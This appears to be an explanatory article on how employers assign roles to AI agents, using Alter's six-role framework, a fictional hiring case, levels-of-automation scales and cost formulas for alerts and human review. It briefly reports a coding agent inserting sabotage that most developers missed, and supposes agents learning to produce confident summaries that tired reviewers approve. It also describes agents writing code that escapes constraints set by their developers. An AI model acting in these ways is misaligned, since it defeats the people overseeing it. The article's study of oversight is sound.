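# Assigning Roles to AI Agents in Workplaces: From Monitoring to Execution

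## The six roles and the work system around them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf, with some freedom to choose the steps. Employers use agents in very different ways. One agent may watch a process and notify a manager when a deadline is slipping, while another contacts job applicants unsupervised. Assigning a role to an agent means deciding what the software does and what the people around it still do. The choice affects how well those people can catch mistakes and how much of their attention the work takes.

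Steven Alter, an information-systems researcher at the University of San Francisco, distinguishes six roles: monitoring, providing information, providing capabilities, controlling activities, coproducing activities and executing activities. He set them out in *Agent Responsibility Framework for Digital Agents*, a conference paper in the Springer volume *Enterprise, Business-Process and Information Systems Modeling*, edited by Augusto, Gill and colleagues (2022). The framework grew out of Alter's attempt to make one dimension of Ben Shneiderman's human-centred AI framework more specific. An early draft had only three roles (support, control and perform).

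### Work systems and agents

Alter starts from the work system, in which people, machines or both use resources to produce something for a customer inside or outside the organisation. Alter (2014), in *Notes on Work System Concepts*, called it a natural unit of analysis for thinking about organisations. Designing an advertisement, paying invoices and manufacturing semiconductors all take place in work systems. Alter calls a work system sociotechnical if people do part of the work; in other work systems, machines do all of it. Work system theory, which is built around this definition, also covers how such systems change, both through planned projects and through the adaptations and workarounds that people invent along the way.

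A firm can hire badly even when its agent ranks job applicants well, because interviewers may ignore the ranking or the best applicants may take other jobs while they wait. An evaluation should therefore cover the whole hiring process, including the agent.

A digital agent is software to which a work system delegates a role, and it doesn't have to use AI. One of Alter's examples is a rule that puts no more than 40% of applicants into some category. The rule is trivial to program, but if the category means "qualified for the job", it can favour one group of people over another.

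An AI agent is a digital agent built on AI, today usually a language model that can use tools and take several steps on its own. Kolt (2026) treats OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, as a turning point. Earlier models only produced content, but Operator types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser to order groceries or book flights with limited human involvement. Such agents attempt a much wider range of tasks than their predecessors, including software engineering and office support, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that their reliability varies.

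Alter's framework predates these products and is deliberately neutral about technology. In the keynote paper *Applications of AI in sociotechnical work systems*, Alter (2024) declined to define AI because, he argued, how a work system uses and maintains an agent matters more than the label.

### Role, responsibility and capability

The framework distinguishes between role, responsibility and capability, which people often confuse. The role is the activity that the work system delegates to the agent. The responsibility is the level of performance expected of the agent in that activity. The capability is what makes the role feasible. For example, if a firm gives an agent the role of ranking applicants, the agent's responsibility might be to deliver the ranking within a day and leave out very few suitable people. Whether it has the capability depends on its model and the data behind it.

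Keeping the terms distinct makes it easier to diagnose failures. If a firm keeps hiring unsuitable people, the agent may lack the capability, the firm may never have decided what error rate it would accept, or ranking may have been the wrong task to delegate. Each problem needs a different fix, and only the first needs better software. The gap between role and capability is especially important with AI agents because a general-purpose agent will attempt many tasks that it doesn't perform reliably.

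Alter orders the six roles only by how directly the agent takes part in carrying out the work, from monitoring, the least direct, to executing, the most direct. The order doesn't show how complex an agent is or how much harm it can do. A monitoring agent may use an elaborate model while an executing agent runs a short script, and a monitoring agent that misses a serious fault can do more harm than an executing agent that sends a badly worded email.

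The framework's second dimension is the kind of work to which a role applies. *Facets of Work* (Alter, 2021) identifies 18 kinds, called facets: making decisions, communicating, providing information, representing reality, applying knowledge, thinking, learning, planning, controlling execution, coordinating, improvising, processing information, performing physical work, performing support work, interacting socially, providing service, creating value and maintaining security. Some facets have names similar to those of the roles, but a facet is an aspect of the work, while a role is what the agent contributes to it. For example, an agent can monitor how a team provides information.

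Alter describes his selection of facets as largely informal. He added a facet when it was easy to understand, widely applicable, expressible as a verb phrase and associated with its own body of knowledge. He accepted overlap between facets, since making a decision normally also involves communicating and processing information. He acknowledges that another researcher might have been satisfied with 3, 15 or 23 facets.

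The six roles and 18 facets give 108 combinations, which serve as prompts for discussion. Alter advises designers to look carefully only at those that matter for their work system. For the decision-making facet, an agent could monitor people's decisions, supply tools for making them, or make them automatically. In hiring, designers considering the planning facet might ask whether an agent could schedule interviews so that they interfere less with the interviewers' other work. The physical work facet matters only if the job includes physical tasks that the firm could sample and assess.

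### A hiring system in six roles

Alter's recurring example is an invented company, PQR Corp (XYZ Corp in the 2024 version), whose hiring was slow, took too much staff effort and brought in people who left before they became productive. He has used versions of it since at least 2020, when it appeared in *Using Work System Theory, Facets of Work, and Dimensions of Smartness*. The company buys two digital agents from a vendor. AlgoComm posts job advertisements, receives applications, sets up interviews and handles other messages to applicants. AlgoRank ranks candidates using the job criteria and a machine-learning application that draws on the vendor's database of qualifications and salaries.

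The hiring process has ten steps, of which agents carry out five and people the other five. AlgoComm publicises the position, and applicants send in their resumes. AlgoRank picks a shortlist, and the hiring manager decides whom on it to interview. AlgoComm sets up the interviews, interviewers hold them and write comments, and AlgoRank evaluates the candidates. The hiring manager then decides whom to hire, AlgoComm notifies the applicants, and the chosen applicant accepts or declines.

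Two years later, the delays are shorter. But applicants and interviewers find AlgoComm mechanical and uninviting, and the company has made three unsuitable hires in six months despite using AlgoRank. Managers have also bypassed the standard process when a talented candidate seemed about to join a competitor.

In this system, AlgoComm mostly executes activities and AlgoRank mostly provides information. AlgoRank is more obviously AI, yet its role is less direct. However, the hiring manager sees only the shortlist, so AlgoRank has in effect executed a rejection for everyone below the cut. An agent's role depends on what a person can still see and change afterwards, not on what its output is called.

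Management could drop the two agents, use them differently, or ask the vendor for changes. Alter suggests one or more uses in each role. He describes what agents might do, but the likely failures and shifts of effort mostly have to be inferred from the case, because the company is fictional and, as Alter acknowledges, his 2022 paper offers no empirical validation. Some real evidence comes from a 2018 article by the surgeon Atul Gawande about a new electronic records system at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in New England. Alter used the article to check whether his facets appear in practice.

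Effort here includes mental workload, the share of a person's limited attention that a task takes up. An agent can reduce the hours a task needs and still raise the mental workload of whoever supervises the agent.

#### Monitoring

A monitoring agent would watch the hiring process for important delays and alert management when a planned round of interviews seems likely to take too much of the interviewers' time. People still carry out every step, and someone has to read each alert, find the cause and act on it. Their effort shifts from looking for problems to sorting through reports of them. Alter notes that monitoring can protect workers' safety but can also support micromanagement.

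The agent can err by staying silent or by sending too many messages. Silence encourages complacency, where people check an automated system less than its error rate warrants. For example, a manager who has received no message for a month may stop looking at the hiring calendar. Too many messages lead to alarm fatigue, where people respond slowly or not at all after many false or unimportant alarms. Gawande reported that ordering medications and lab tests set off dozens of alerts a day, most of them irrelevant, and that a person had to review every one.

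#### Providing information

Here an agent would scan applications for points of fit and misfit, or compare current applicants with past ones. The hiring manager still makes the judgement but spends less time reading resumes. The manager must then check the agent's work, though, and a thorough check means going back to the resumes, which uses up much of the time saved. Poorly chosen information also creates work for the next reader. In Gawande's account, doctors pasted whole imaging reports into patient records because the software made that easier than selecting the relevant details, and their colleagues then had to search through the pages.

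The typical human error in this role is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave no alert, despite other available evidence. For example, a manager might pass over an applicant with an excellent work sample because AlgoRank placed her fortieth. The information may also be skewed, since the data behind a ranking can contain bias or leave people out.

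Research on real hiring suggests that neither problem is easy to see from inside one firm. In an interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), researchers reported considerable bias in an algorithmic hiring system, although the vendor's own aggregated audits had shown no measurable bias. They also found that when many employers rely on the same vendor, some applicants may get no interviews anywhere. A hiring manager at PQR Corp could check every shortlist carefully and never notice this second effect.

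#### Providing capabilities

An agent in this role gives interviewers and managers analytical, visual and computational tools for comparing applicants and putting their impressions into words. People do the work and choose when to use the tools. They can choose badly, for instance by treating a chart built from three interviewers' hunches as a measurement. Learning and operating the software can also take considerable effort. One of Gawande's colleagues complained that ordering a mammogram used to take her one click and now took three more. A tool can also save effort in one job and add it to another. An office assistant at the same organisation said that each new system removed some of her tasks, such as sorting records and drafting letters, and left the doctors to do them.

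#### Controlling activities

A controlling agent would inspect the documents that the hiring process generates for evidence of bias, needless delay or mistreatment of applicants, so that these problems are corrected quickly. Alter's 2024 paper describes the role more broadly and includes enforcing business rules, giving immediate feedback, notifying managers and raising alarms when conditions go out of bounds. The use of such powers by software to assign, direct, evaluate or discipline workers is usually called algorithmic management.

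The 2024 list creates an overlap between monitoring and control. In the 2022 paper, monitoring agents send messages to management, so the same message could fall under either role. A signal such as an alarm, which reports that some value has passed a limit, counts as monitoring if it only notifies a person and as control if it blocks or changes an activity. After a notification, nothing happens until somebody responds, but once an agent has blocked an activity, a person has to undo the block.

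People under a controlling agent still do the work, within limits, and handle cases the rules don't fit. Much of the effort moves to writing the rules and keeping them current. A bad rule does damage quickly because it applies to everyone at once. A good rule can still block sensible exceptions. Strict enforcement at PQR Corp, for example, would have stopped the managers who bypassed the process to keep a strong candidate. In Gawande's article, the chief clinical officer welcomed controls that prevented nonstandard treatments for heart failure, while Gawande thought that controls on changing the system had throttled doctors' ability to solve problems by experimenting.

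#### Coproducing activities

Coproduction means people and an agent reach a result together through complementary responsibilities. In Alter's example, an agent conducts screening interviews at times that suit the applicants. Interviewers judge which recorded answers matter, and the agent picks out those excerpts for them.

The weak point is the handoff between the agent and the interviewer. An excerpt may omit the sentence that qualified it, and an interviewer who sees a tidy set of clips may assume that the agent has covered the rest of the conversation. When a poor hire results, each contribution can look adequate on its own. People therefore spend less effort conducting interviews and more agreeing who covers what and checking what is handed over.

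#### Executing activities

An executing agent would search professional networks, contractors' listings and old applications for candidates and send them inquiries. Nobody at the company writes the messages or approves the names. People still set the goal and deal with the results, but their effort shifts to writing careful instructions beforehand and inspecting or repairing the work afterward. Errors take effect before anyone sees them. An agent that misreads a job requirement could send several hundred unsuitable inquiries in an afternoon, and a person would have to apologize for them.

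Alter also considers a company that fills easily replaceable jobs from a large pool of applicants. Such a company might let a version of AlgoComm handle all communication and a version of AlgoRank decide whom to hire. People would still implement and maintain the software, but no one on the company's side would take part in the hiring itself.

### Who takes the initiative

An agent's role does not determine whether the person or the agent starts an exchange. Alter arranges the possibilities by how much initiative each side takes. At one end people do everything, and at the other agents do everything, so the two do not engage with each other in either case. Three modes lie in between.

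With a machine in the loop, people perform the main steps and occasionally ask the agent for status information or suggestions, as when a hiring manager reads the applications herself and asks AlgoRank for a second opinion. With shared initiative, either side may start the exchange. The agent might warn that a strong applicant has waited three weeks and ask whether to bring the interview forward, or the manager might ask about the applicant's history unprompted. With a human in the loop, the agent performs the most important activities itself and asks a person for confirmation or instructions when a situation requires human judgement. A common form is the approval prompt, in which the agent asks a person to allow one action before taking it.

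Of the three modes, the person does least in "human in the loop." This mode also differs from human oversight, which is a person's ability to understand, check, stop or reverse what an agent does. The manager can be in the loop and still have little oversight. If AlgoRank refers only doubtful cases to her, she never sees the cases it got wrong with high confidence. If it refers every case, she may have ten seconds for each.

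The framework has changed little in outline since 2022. *Responsibility Modeling for Operational Contributions of Algorithmic Agents* (Alter, 2022) extended it to robotic process automation, in which software performs routine office procedures. *How Can You Verify that I Am Using AI?* (Alter, 2023) added a companion framework with six criteria that different stakeholders might use to evaluate an agent. *The Design Challenge of Using Intelligent Agents to Make Work Systems Smarter* (Alter, 2025) applied the spectrum of roles and the facets to what Alter now calls intelligent agents.

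*Teaming Up With Intelligent Agents* (2024) makes a more basic criticism. It likens work system theory's view of technology to a person handing a task to an agent, and argues that this two-party picture no longer covers all cases. Software engineers who use coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, for example, have to combine the work of several people and several agents in one project. Alter's definitions can cover part of this, because he allows nonhumans to delegate, so one agent may assign a role to another. The definitions help less with the people involved. When one agent writes code, a second tests it and a third merges it, each has a role that fits the spectrum, but a designer still has to decide which person can stop the process, and at what point.

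## Scales that divide work between people and machines

Alter's six roles belong to a line of research that began with air traffic control in 1951. Since then, engineers and psychologists have produced several scales for dividing work between people and machines. Most rank the level of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does and how much say the person keeps. Alter's invented company uses AlgoRank to screen job applications, and each scale describes that task differently.

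### From the Fitts list to ten levels

In a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better. According to the list, people are better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines are better at reacting fast, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once. Engineers nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

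Under the Fitts list, an agent would check 400 applications for a required licence, and a recruiter would judge whether an unusual career suits the job. The division is less obvious now that language models can also read and summarise such a career. Someone has to measure how well people and agents each do the task, and such measurements are scarce. Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that Fitts and his colleagues already saw the need for them, and quote a 1985 paper by Price, who wrote that the data did not exist and probably never would.

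The Fitts list assigns each task to one side. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described degrees of sharing instead, in a study of people who operate undersea vehicles remotely. For a decision about one job applicant, their ten levels, in the form that later papers usually cite, would be:

1. The recruiter decides and acts without help from the computer.
2. The computer lists all the options, such as interview, reject or hold.
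3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the recruiter approves.
6. It gives the recruiter a limited time to veto the recommendation, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the recruiter.
8. It acts, and informs her only if she asks.
9. It acts, and informs her only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the recruiter.

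At level 5, the recruiter gets an approval prompt, and the applicant waits until she answers it. At level 6, the applicant can be rejected if the recruiter doesn't respond. From level 7 upward, the recruiter has no say before the system acts, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she learns afterwards.

### Four stages, each with its own level

A single level of automation describes an agent poorly if the agent automates one part of a job and leaves another to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided tasks into four stages, each of which can have a different level: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. When a firm screens job applicants, these stages correspond to collecting the applications, scoring them, choosing whom to interview,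 and sending the invitations and rejections. The firm could automate the collecting, scoring and sending almost completely but let the agent only recommend whom to interview.

The model includes a procedure for choosing the levels. A designer picks the stages to automate and a provisional level for each. She then considers the effects on people's mental workload and situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next), and the risks of complacency and loss of skill. If a level does badly on these criteria, she changes it and checks again. Finally, she considers secondary criteria, including the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions or actions, and revises the levels if necessary.

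Suppose a firm starts with level 6 for rejections. On Monday morning the recruiter finds 200 pending rejections and has three hours to veto any of them, which is too little time to read them properly. After a year, she may also have forgotten what a weak application looks like. The designer therefore lowers the decision stage to level 4. The secondary criteria support the change, because good applicants rejected by mistake rarely report the error. But the procedure has no formula for weighing workload against skill or reliability, so two careful designers could settle on different levels.

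### High automation with high human control

Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist whose human-centred AI framework was Alter's starting point, puts human control and automation on separate axes and argues that designers can achieve high levels of both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer previews the picture, can adjust it and decides when to take it. Shneiderman objects to a single scale from full human control to full automation, because any gain in automation then looks like a loss of control. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) draws on both Shneiderman and the four-stage model to distinguish between who does which work, how far a machine automates it, and how much control people keep.

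In screening, an agent could read and score every application while the recruiter sets the criteria. She could drop the degree requirement, immediately see how the shortlist changes, and restore any rejected applicant before a message goes out. Controls that cover the whole pool work well because one adjustment applies to all 400 applicants. But if the recruiter has to inspect every rejection herself, she loses most of the time that automation saved, and the trade-off between automation and human control that Shneiderman wanted to escape returns.

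### Five parts for the user

More recent scales deal with AI agents specifically. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to act without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the part that the user plays:

- **Operator (level 1).** The recruiter plans the screening and reads the applications. She calls on the agent for summaries or comparisons.
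- **Collaborator (level 2).** The recruiter and the agent plan together and divide the applications. She can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent does most of the screening and asks for the recruiter's views, for instance on whether experience abroad should count. She can request changes but may be unable to take over directly.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent involves the recruiter only when it gets stuck or needs permission for a consequential action, such as sending rejections.
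- **Observer (level 5).** The agent screens, rejects and invites applicants by itself. The recruiter can read its activity log and shut it off, but she can't redirect it.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from an agent's capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a simple agent run alone on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

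They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find that level, evaluators would first run the agent on a set of tasks without a user. If it missed a required success rate, they would let a user give approvals, then feedback, and so on until it passed. However, the test does not separate autonomy from competence. An agent that never consults anyone but performs badly would fail the first round, and if it cannot accept help, it would fail the later rounds too.

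### Where the scales and the six roles part

The definitions in these scales suggest the correspondences in the table, although the researchers did not design the scales to match Alter's roles. Shneiderman's framework has no column because an agent in any of the six roles can leave people with a lot of control or only a little.

| Role, with a screening example | Fitts list | Sheridan and Verplank | Parasuraman and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
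|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: warns that applications have waited too long | Machine does the routine watching | No clear level; 4 if it recommends a response | Information acquisition and some analysis | No fixed level; 5 if it runs unattended |
| Providing information: ranks applicants | Machine calculates, person judges | 2 to 4 | Information analysis; also decision selection if there is a cut-off | Usually 1 |
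| Providing capabilities: supplies comparison tools | Machine calculates, person judges | No clear level; closest to 1 or 2 | Mostly information analysis | 1 |
| Controlling activities: blocks an invitation that breaks a rule | Machine applies the fixed rule | Usually 7 to 10 for the block itself | Decision selection and action implementation | No clear level for the person it blocks |
| Coproducing activities: interviews applicants and picks out excerpts for people to judge | Each side does what it does better | Differs between subtasks | Differs between stages | 2, sometimes 3 |
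| Executing activities: sends invitations and rejections | Machine handles the volume | 5 to 10 | Action implementation, often with decision selection | 3 to 5 |

The mapping is weakest for control. Alter ranks it below coproduction because a controlling agent takes less part in carrying out the work. But an agent can do little of the work and still have power over the people who do it. If a coproducing agent picks a misleading excerpt from an interview, the interviewer can play the full recording and disagree. A controlling agent that blocks every invitation to an applicant scoring below 70 may leave the interviewer with no way to disagree, even though the agent has never conducted an interview or written to an applicant.

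The five user levels don't show this power either, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services. In this example, that is probably the head of personnel, who may write every rule and approve every change. She controls the agent closely, but the recruiters whose work it blocks have no control over it. A designer describing human control therefore has to say who holds it.

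Monitoring causes a smaller mismatch. It is the least direct of Alter's roles, yet a monitoring agent often runs for weeks without human involvement, which makes it highly autonomous in Feng and colleagues' sense. Its position on their scale depends on how it runs and indicates little about how much it can change.

### Do levels predict anything?

Engineers have hoped that levels of automation would also let them predict how raising the level would affect people's workload, awareness and errors. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study process control in realistic simulators, argue that 65 years of work have not produced reliable predictions for complex workplaces. They examined a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that had found support for such predictions in 18 experiments, and noted that only four of these included participants other than students. They found little sign of a consistent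 pattern across those four and a study of their own with licensed nuclear operators. Five studies are too few to show that levels have no effect in complex workplaces, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the scales may predict behaviour in simple settings.

Practitioners have also had trouble with these scales. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that wrote policies around a simple hierarchy of automation levels. Several airlines later dropped those policies because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

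A more basic criticism is that work doesn't come in separate pieces, so a designer can't hand one to a machine and leave the others unchanged. Sidney Dekker and David Woods made this argument in their 2002 paper "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?" When AlgoRank reads the applications, for example, the hiring manager's remaining decision changes too, because she no longer knows what the whole pool looks like. Parasuraman and colleagues had themselves warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. The two groups disagree over whether a set of levels can describe that change well enough to guide a design.

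David Kaber, an industrial engineer, called for more detailed levels of automation that describe how people actually respond at each level (*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, 2019). His example was a more detailed version of the scale that the engineering society SAE publishes for automated vehicles. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber concedes that individual experiments conflict, but defends the scales as handy and as the best help researchers can currently offer designers. They reply that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy in safety-critical work, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it.

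The scales are easier to defend as vocabulary. A recruiter who knows that an agent is at "level 6" knows exactly what will happen if she ignores a message, whether or not the level predicts how tired she will be. Problems arise when people treat a level as a measure of risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) maps Feng's levels 1 and 2 to low risk, 3 and 4 to medium and 5 to high. It limits the problem by also scoring an agent on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and authority to act. A high score on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier, so a level 2 screening agent would count as high-risk if its actions were irreversible.

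### Colleagues or tools

Researchers also disagree about whether people should think of agents as colleagues or as tools. Those who see them as colleagues point out that people and agents who share a task depend on each other. For example, an interviewer needs to know which applicants the agent has spoken to, where it got stuck and who acts next. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) frames agents as teammates. At one level of its scale, the agent decides when to return control to a person, which is hard to describe as the behaviour of a tool.

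Shneiderman prefers tools to teammates because he thinks the teammate metaphor encourages designers to imitate people instead of building powerful devices that people direct and are responsible for. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) add in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that humanlike behaviour can lead users to trust and rely on an agent too much.

Neither word gives workers enough guidance. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which users were unsure of their own role. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give instructions because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go. Jamieson and Skraaning welcome research on teamwork but warn against relying on any single metaphor. When they worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, the open questions were more specific,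 such as whether a crew should deal with many agents or one, and whether one operator or the whole crew should talk to it.

The colleague metaphor is most useful for coproduction, where handoffs matter, and adds little to the design of an alarm. It also doesn't determine who is accountable. An agent can report its progress as a good teammate would, but the employer is still accountable for every rejection the agent sends.

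### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. Their five-level scale ranks agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the first level, the model only produces output. At the second, it chooses between paths in the program, and at the third, it selects tools and their inputs. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and whether to continue, and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They use "fully autonomous" for the fifth level, where the new code can go beyond constraints that people set in advance.

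The argument rests on what developers can prevent. At the first four levels, they decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, stop an agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may create a way to do this that nobody thought to block. Autonomy also lets errors accumulate, since a wrong choice of tool early on can spoil every later step. If a malicious outsider takes over the agent, broader access lets them do more damage.

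Mitchell and colleagues considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety, efficiency and equity. They found that greater autonomy increases some benefits, particularly assistance and efficiency, but also increases risks to safety, security and privacy. They saw no clear benefit in full autonomy itself. They drew on research literature, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. These sources support their account of how harm could occur, but don't show how often harm occurs or that it always outweighs the benefits.

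In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example shows the value of human judgement, but those people had a second source of information, which a recruiter who sees only an agent's summary does not have.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could offset human error and irrationality. They add that artificial general intelligence, which many of them expect to be fully autonomous, could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) calls full autonomy premature at the current stage of development, which leaves room for it later.

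Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they allow two exceptions. The first is a task so complex that human intervention demonstrably makes the result worse. The second is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. An agent that rejects real applicants does not qualify for the second exception, and to claim the first, its developer would need evidence that human intervention makes the results worse.

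This disagreement comes partly from two meanings of "fully autonomous". A coding agent that writes and runs new programs but asks permission before consequential actions could reach the top level of Mitchell's scale, yet only level 4 of Feng's. A ban based on Mitchell's definition would cover all agents that run their own code, including many programming assistants, while one based on Feng's would cover only agents that give the user no way to be involved except an off switch.

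People may not be able to provide the control that Mitchell and colleagues want to preserve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends human involvement where mistakes could cause serious harm, but acknowledges that it is often impractical because decisions come too quickly and people trust the system too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences. It recommends human decisions at defined points, based on the risk and reversibility of the action, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. For example, a recruiter might review an agent's first thousand rejections individually and later ones in batches. However, an agent that has handled ordinary applications well may still mishandle unusual ones.

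Two members of the 2025 team have since co-written *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which argues that their earlier remedy has a problem because overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Plans, tool calls and approval prompts arrive faster than users can assess them, and users get less practice at the underlying work. If developers then train the agent on users' approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, although some research supports each part of it.

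Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi still want human oversight, but they want developers and employers to design it around the overseer's limits. A recruiter could record her own view of an applicant before seeing the agent's, spend some days screening without the agent, and take breaks from reviewing. The employer could plant known errors in the agent's output and check whether she catches them. The researchers acknowledge that such checks are also a form of workplace surveillance, and that a manager could reuse the results to judge her performance.

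## Calculating when to alert, when to review and how many agents to supervise

Human oversight takes attention, so an employer has to decide how suspicious a case must look before the software raises an alarm, which of an agent's actions a person should check, and how many agents that person can supervise. Simple formulas give a first estimate for each decision, but each formula leaves out something about how people behave.

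### How many alarms are true

A detector can be right about nearly every case while most of its alarms are false. Suppose an agent checks 10,000 supplier invoices for duplicates, and 1% of them, or 100, are duplicates. The agent flags 90% of the duplicates (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of the genuine invoices (its specificity). It therefore raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones (5% of the 9,900 genuine invoices). Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, point to a duplicate.

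The general formula uses the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real (here 1%):

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If a clerk spends two minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes 19.5 hours, including 16.5 hours on genuine invoices. An agent that caught every duplicate would raise the share of true alarms to only 17%, whereas raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would increase it to 48%. The base rate matters even more. In a vendor's test where half the invoices are duplicates, 95% of the same agent's alarms would be true. A buyer therefore needs to know how common the problem is in both the test data and the firm.

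### Where to set the alarm threshold

Many detectors give each case a score, and someone chooses the score at which an alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more duplicates but also produces more false alarms. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, provides a rule for choosing it. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm, and q the probability that a particular invoice is a duplicate, given what the agent has found. Silence then costs q × M on average, and an alarm costs (1 − q) × F. The alarm is worth raising when silence would cost more, which happens when

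q > F ÷ (F + M)

If paying a duplicate costs $500 (M) and a false alarm wastes $10 of the clerk's time (F), the alert threshold is 10 ÷ 510, or about 2%. Written as a likelihood ratio, the same rule requires the evidence to be more than [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × (F ÷ M) times as likely to come from a duplicate as from a genuine invoice. With a base rate of 1%, that is 99 × 0.02, or about twice as likely.

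The table compares the agent described above with a stricter setting that catches 70% of duplicates and ignores 99% of genuine invoices. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Setting | Duplicates missed | False alarms | Total cost at $10 per false alarm | Total cost at $100 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 100 | 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Loose (90% sensitivity, 95% specificity) | 10 | 495 | $9,950 | $54,500 |
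| Strict (70% sensitivity, 99% specificity) | 30 | 99 | $15,990 | $24,900 |

When false alarms are cheap, the loose setting is best even though 85% of its alarms are false, so a high proportion of false alarms doesn't by itself show that the threshold is wrong. When each false alarm costs $100, for instance because it blocks a payment a supplier is waiting for, the loose setting is worse than having no alarms. An agent that blocks payments should therefore usually need stronger evidence than one that only notifies the clerk.

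The rule assumes that people respond to the 500th alarm as carefully as to the first, which is a weak assumption. Suppose alarm fatigue leads the clerk to deal with only 60% of alarms under the loose setting, but 95% under the strict one. At $10 per false alarm she handles, the loose setting now costs about $26,000 and the strict one about $17,700, so the strict setting becomes cheaper. An employer using the rule has to measure how people respond at each setting, because the detector's accuracy figures don't include this.

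Estimating what each alert is worth to its recipient can limit the problem. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, built assistants that did this for army units with hundreds of members and for small teams of robots. The assistants compared incoming reports with the team's plan and alerted the controller when an event threatened the plan or a team member. A common difficulty was that one problem could set off a series of alerts as events moved further from the plan. According to domain experts, fewer than 10% of the alerts were unwanted, whereas Wilkins and colleagues cite a false-alarm rate of 86% in a children's intensive care unit. However, the share of unwanted alerts doesn't measure how many useful ones the software held back.

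### When a check pays for itself

Having a person check an agent's action pays when the check prevents more loss than it costs:

error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose an agent pays invoices and gets 2% of the payments wrong, each error costs $500, and each check costs $2 in clerk time. Without checks, the average loss is $10 per payment. A clerk who catches half the errors saves an average of $5 per payment for the $2 each check costs. She breaks even if she catches 20%, because 20% of $10 is $2.

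Reviewers don't always meet that threshold, even though it looks low. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Hidden sabotage is probably harder to spot than a wrong payment, but at a catch rate of 6%, a $2 check would save only 60 cents.

Reviewers also stop actions that were correct. If a clerk blocks some proper payments, the firm may owe late fees or annoy a supplier. The fuller rule adds this cost to the right-hand side:

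error rate × share caught × cost of an error > cost of the check + (1 − error rate) × share of correct actions blocked × cost of a wrong block

If the clerk blocks 1% of correct payments and each wrong block costs $50, she has to catch about 25% of errors for review to break even. If she blocks 5%, she has to catch about 45%. If she blocks 5% and each wrong block costs $200, review would lose money even if she caught every error.

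Catching an error also has a cost, because someone must redo the work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this cost in a formal model, in which a worker chooses how often to delegate a task and how much effort to put into verification, and redoes the task when she finds an error. More thorough verification catches more errors but takes more effort. If redoing a payment costs $40, the net benefit of catching an error falls from $500 to $460 and the break-even catch rate rises from 20% to about 22%. The model also implies that an employer can't pick reviewers only by how well they do the original work. Before AI, a worker's efficiency at the task was what mattered, but with delegation her ability to verify matters too.

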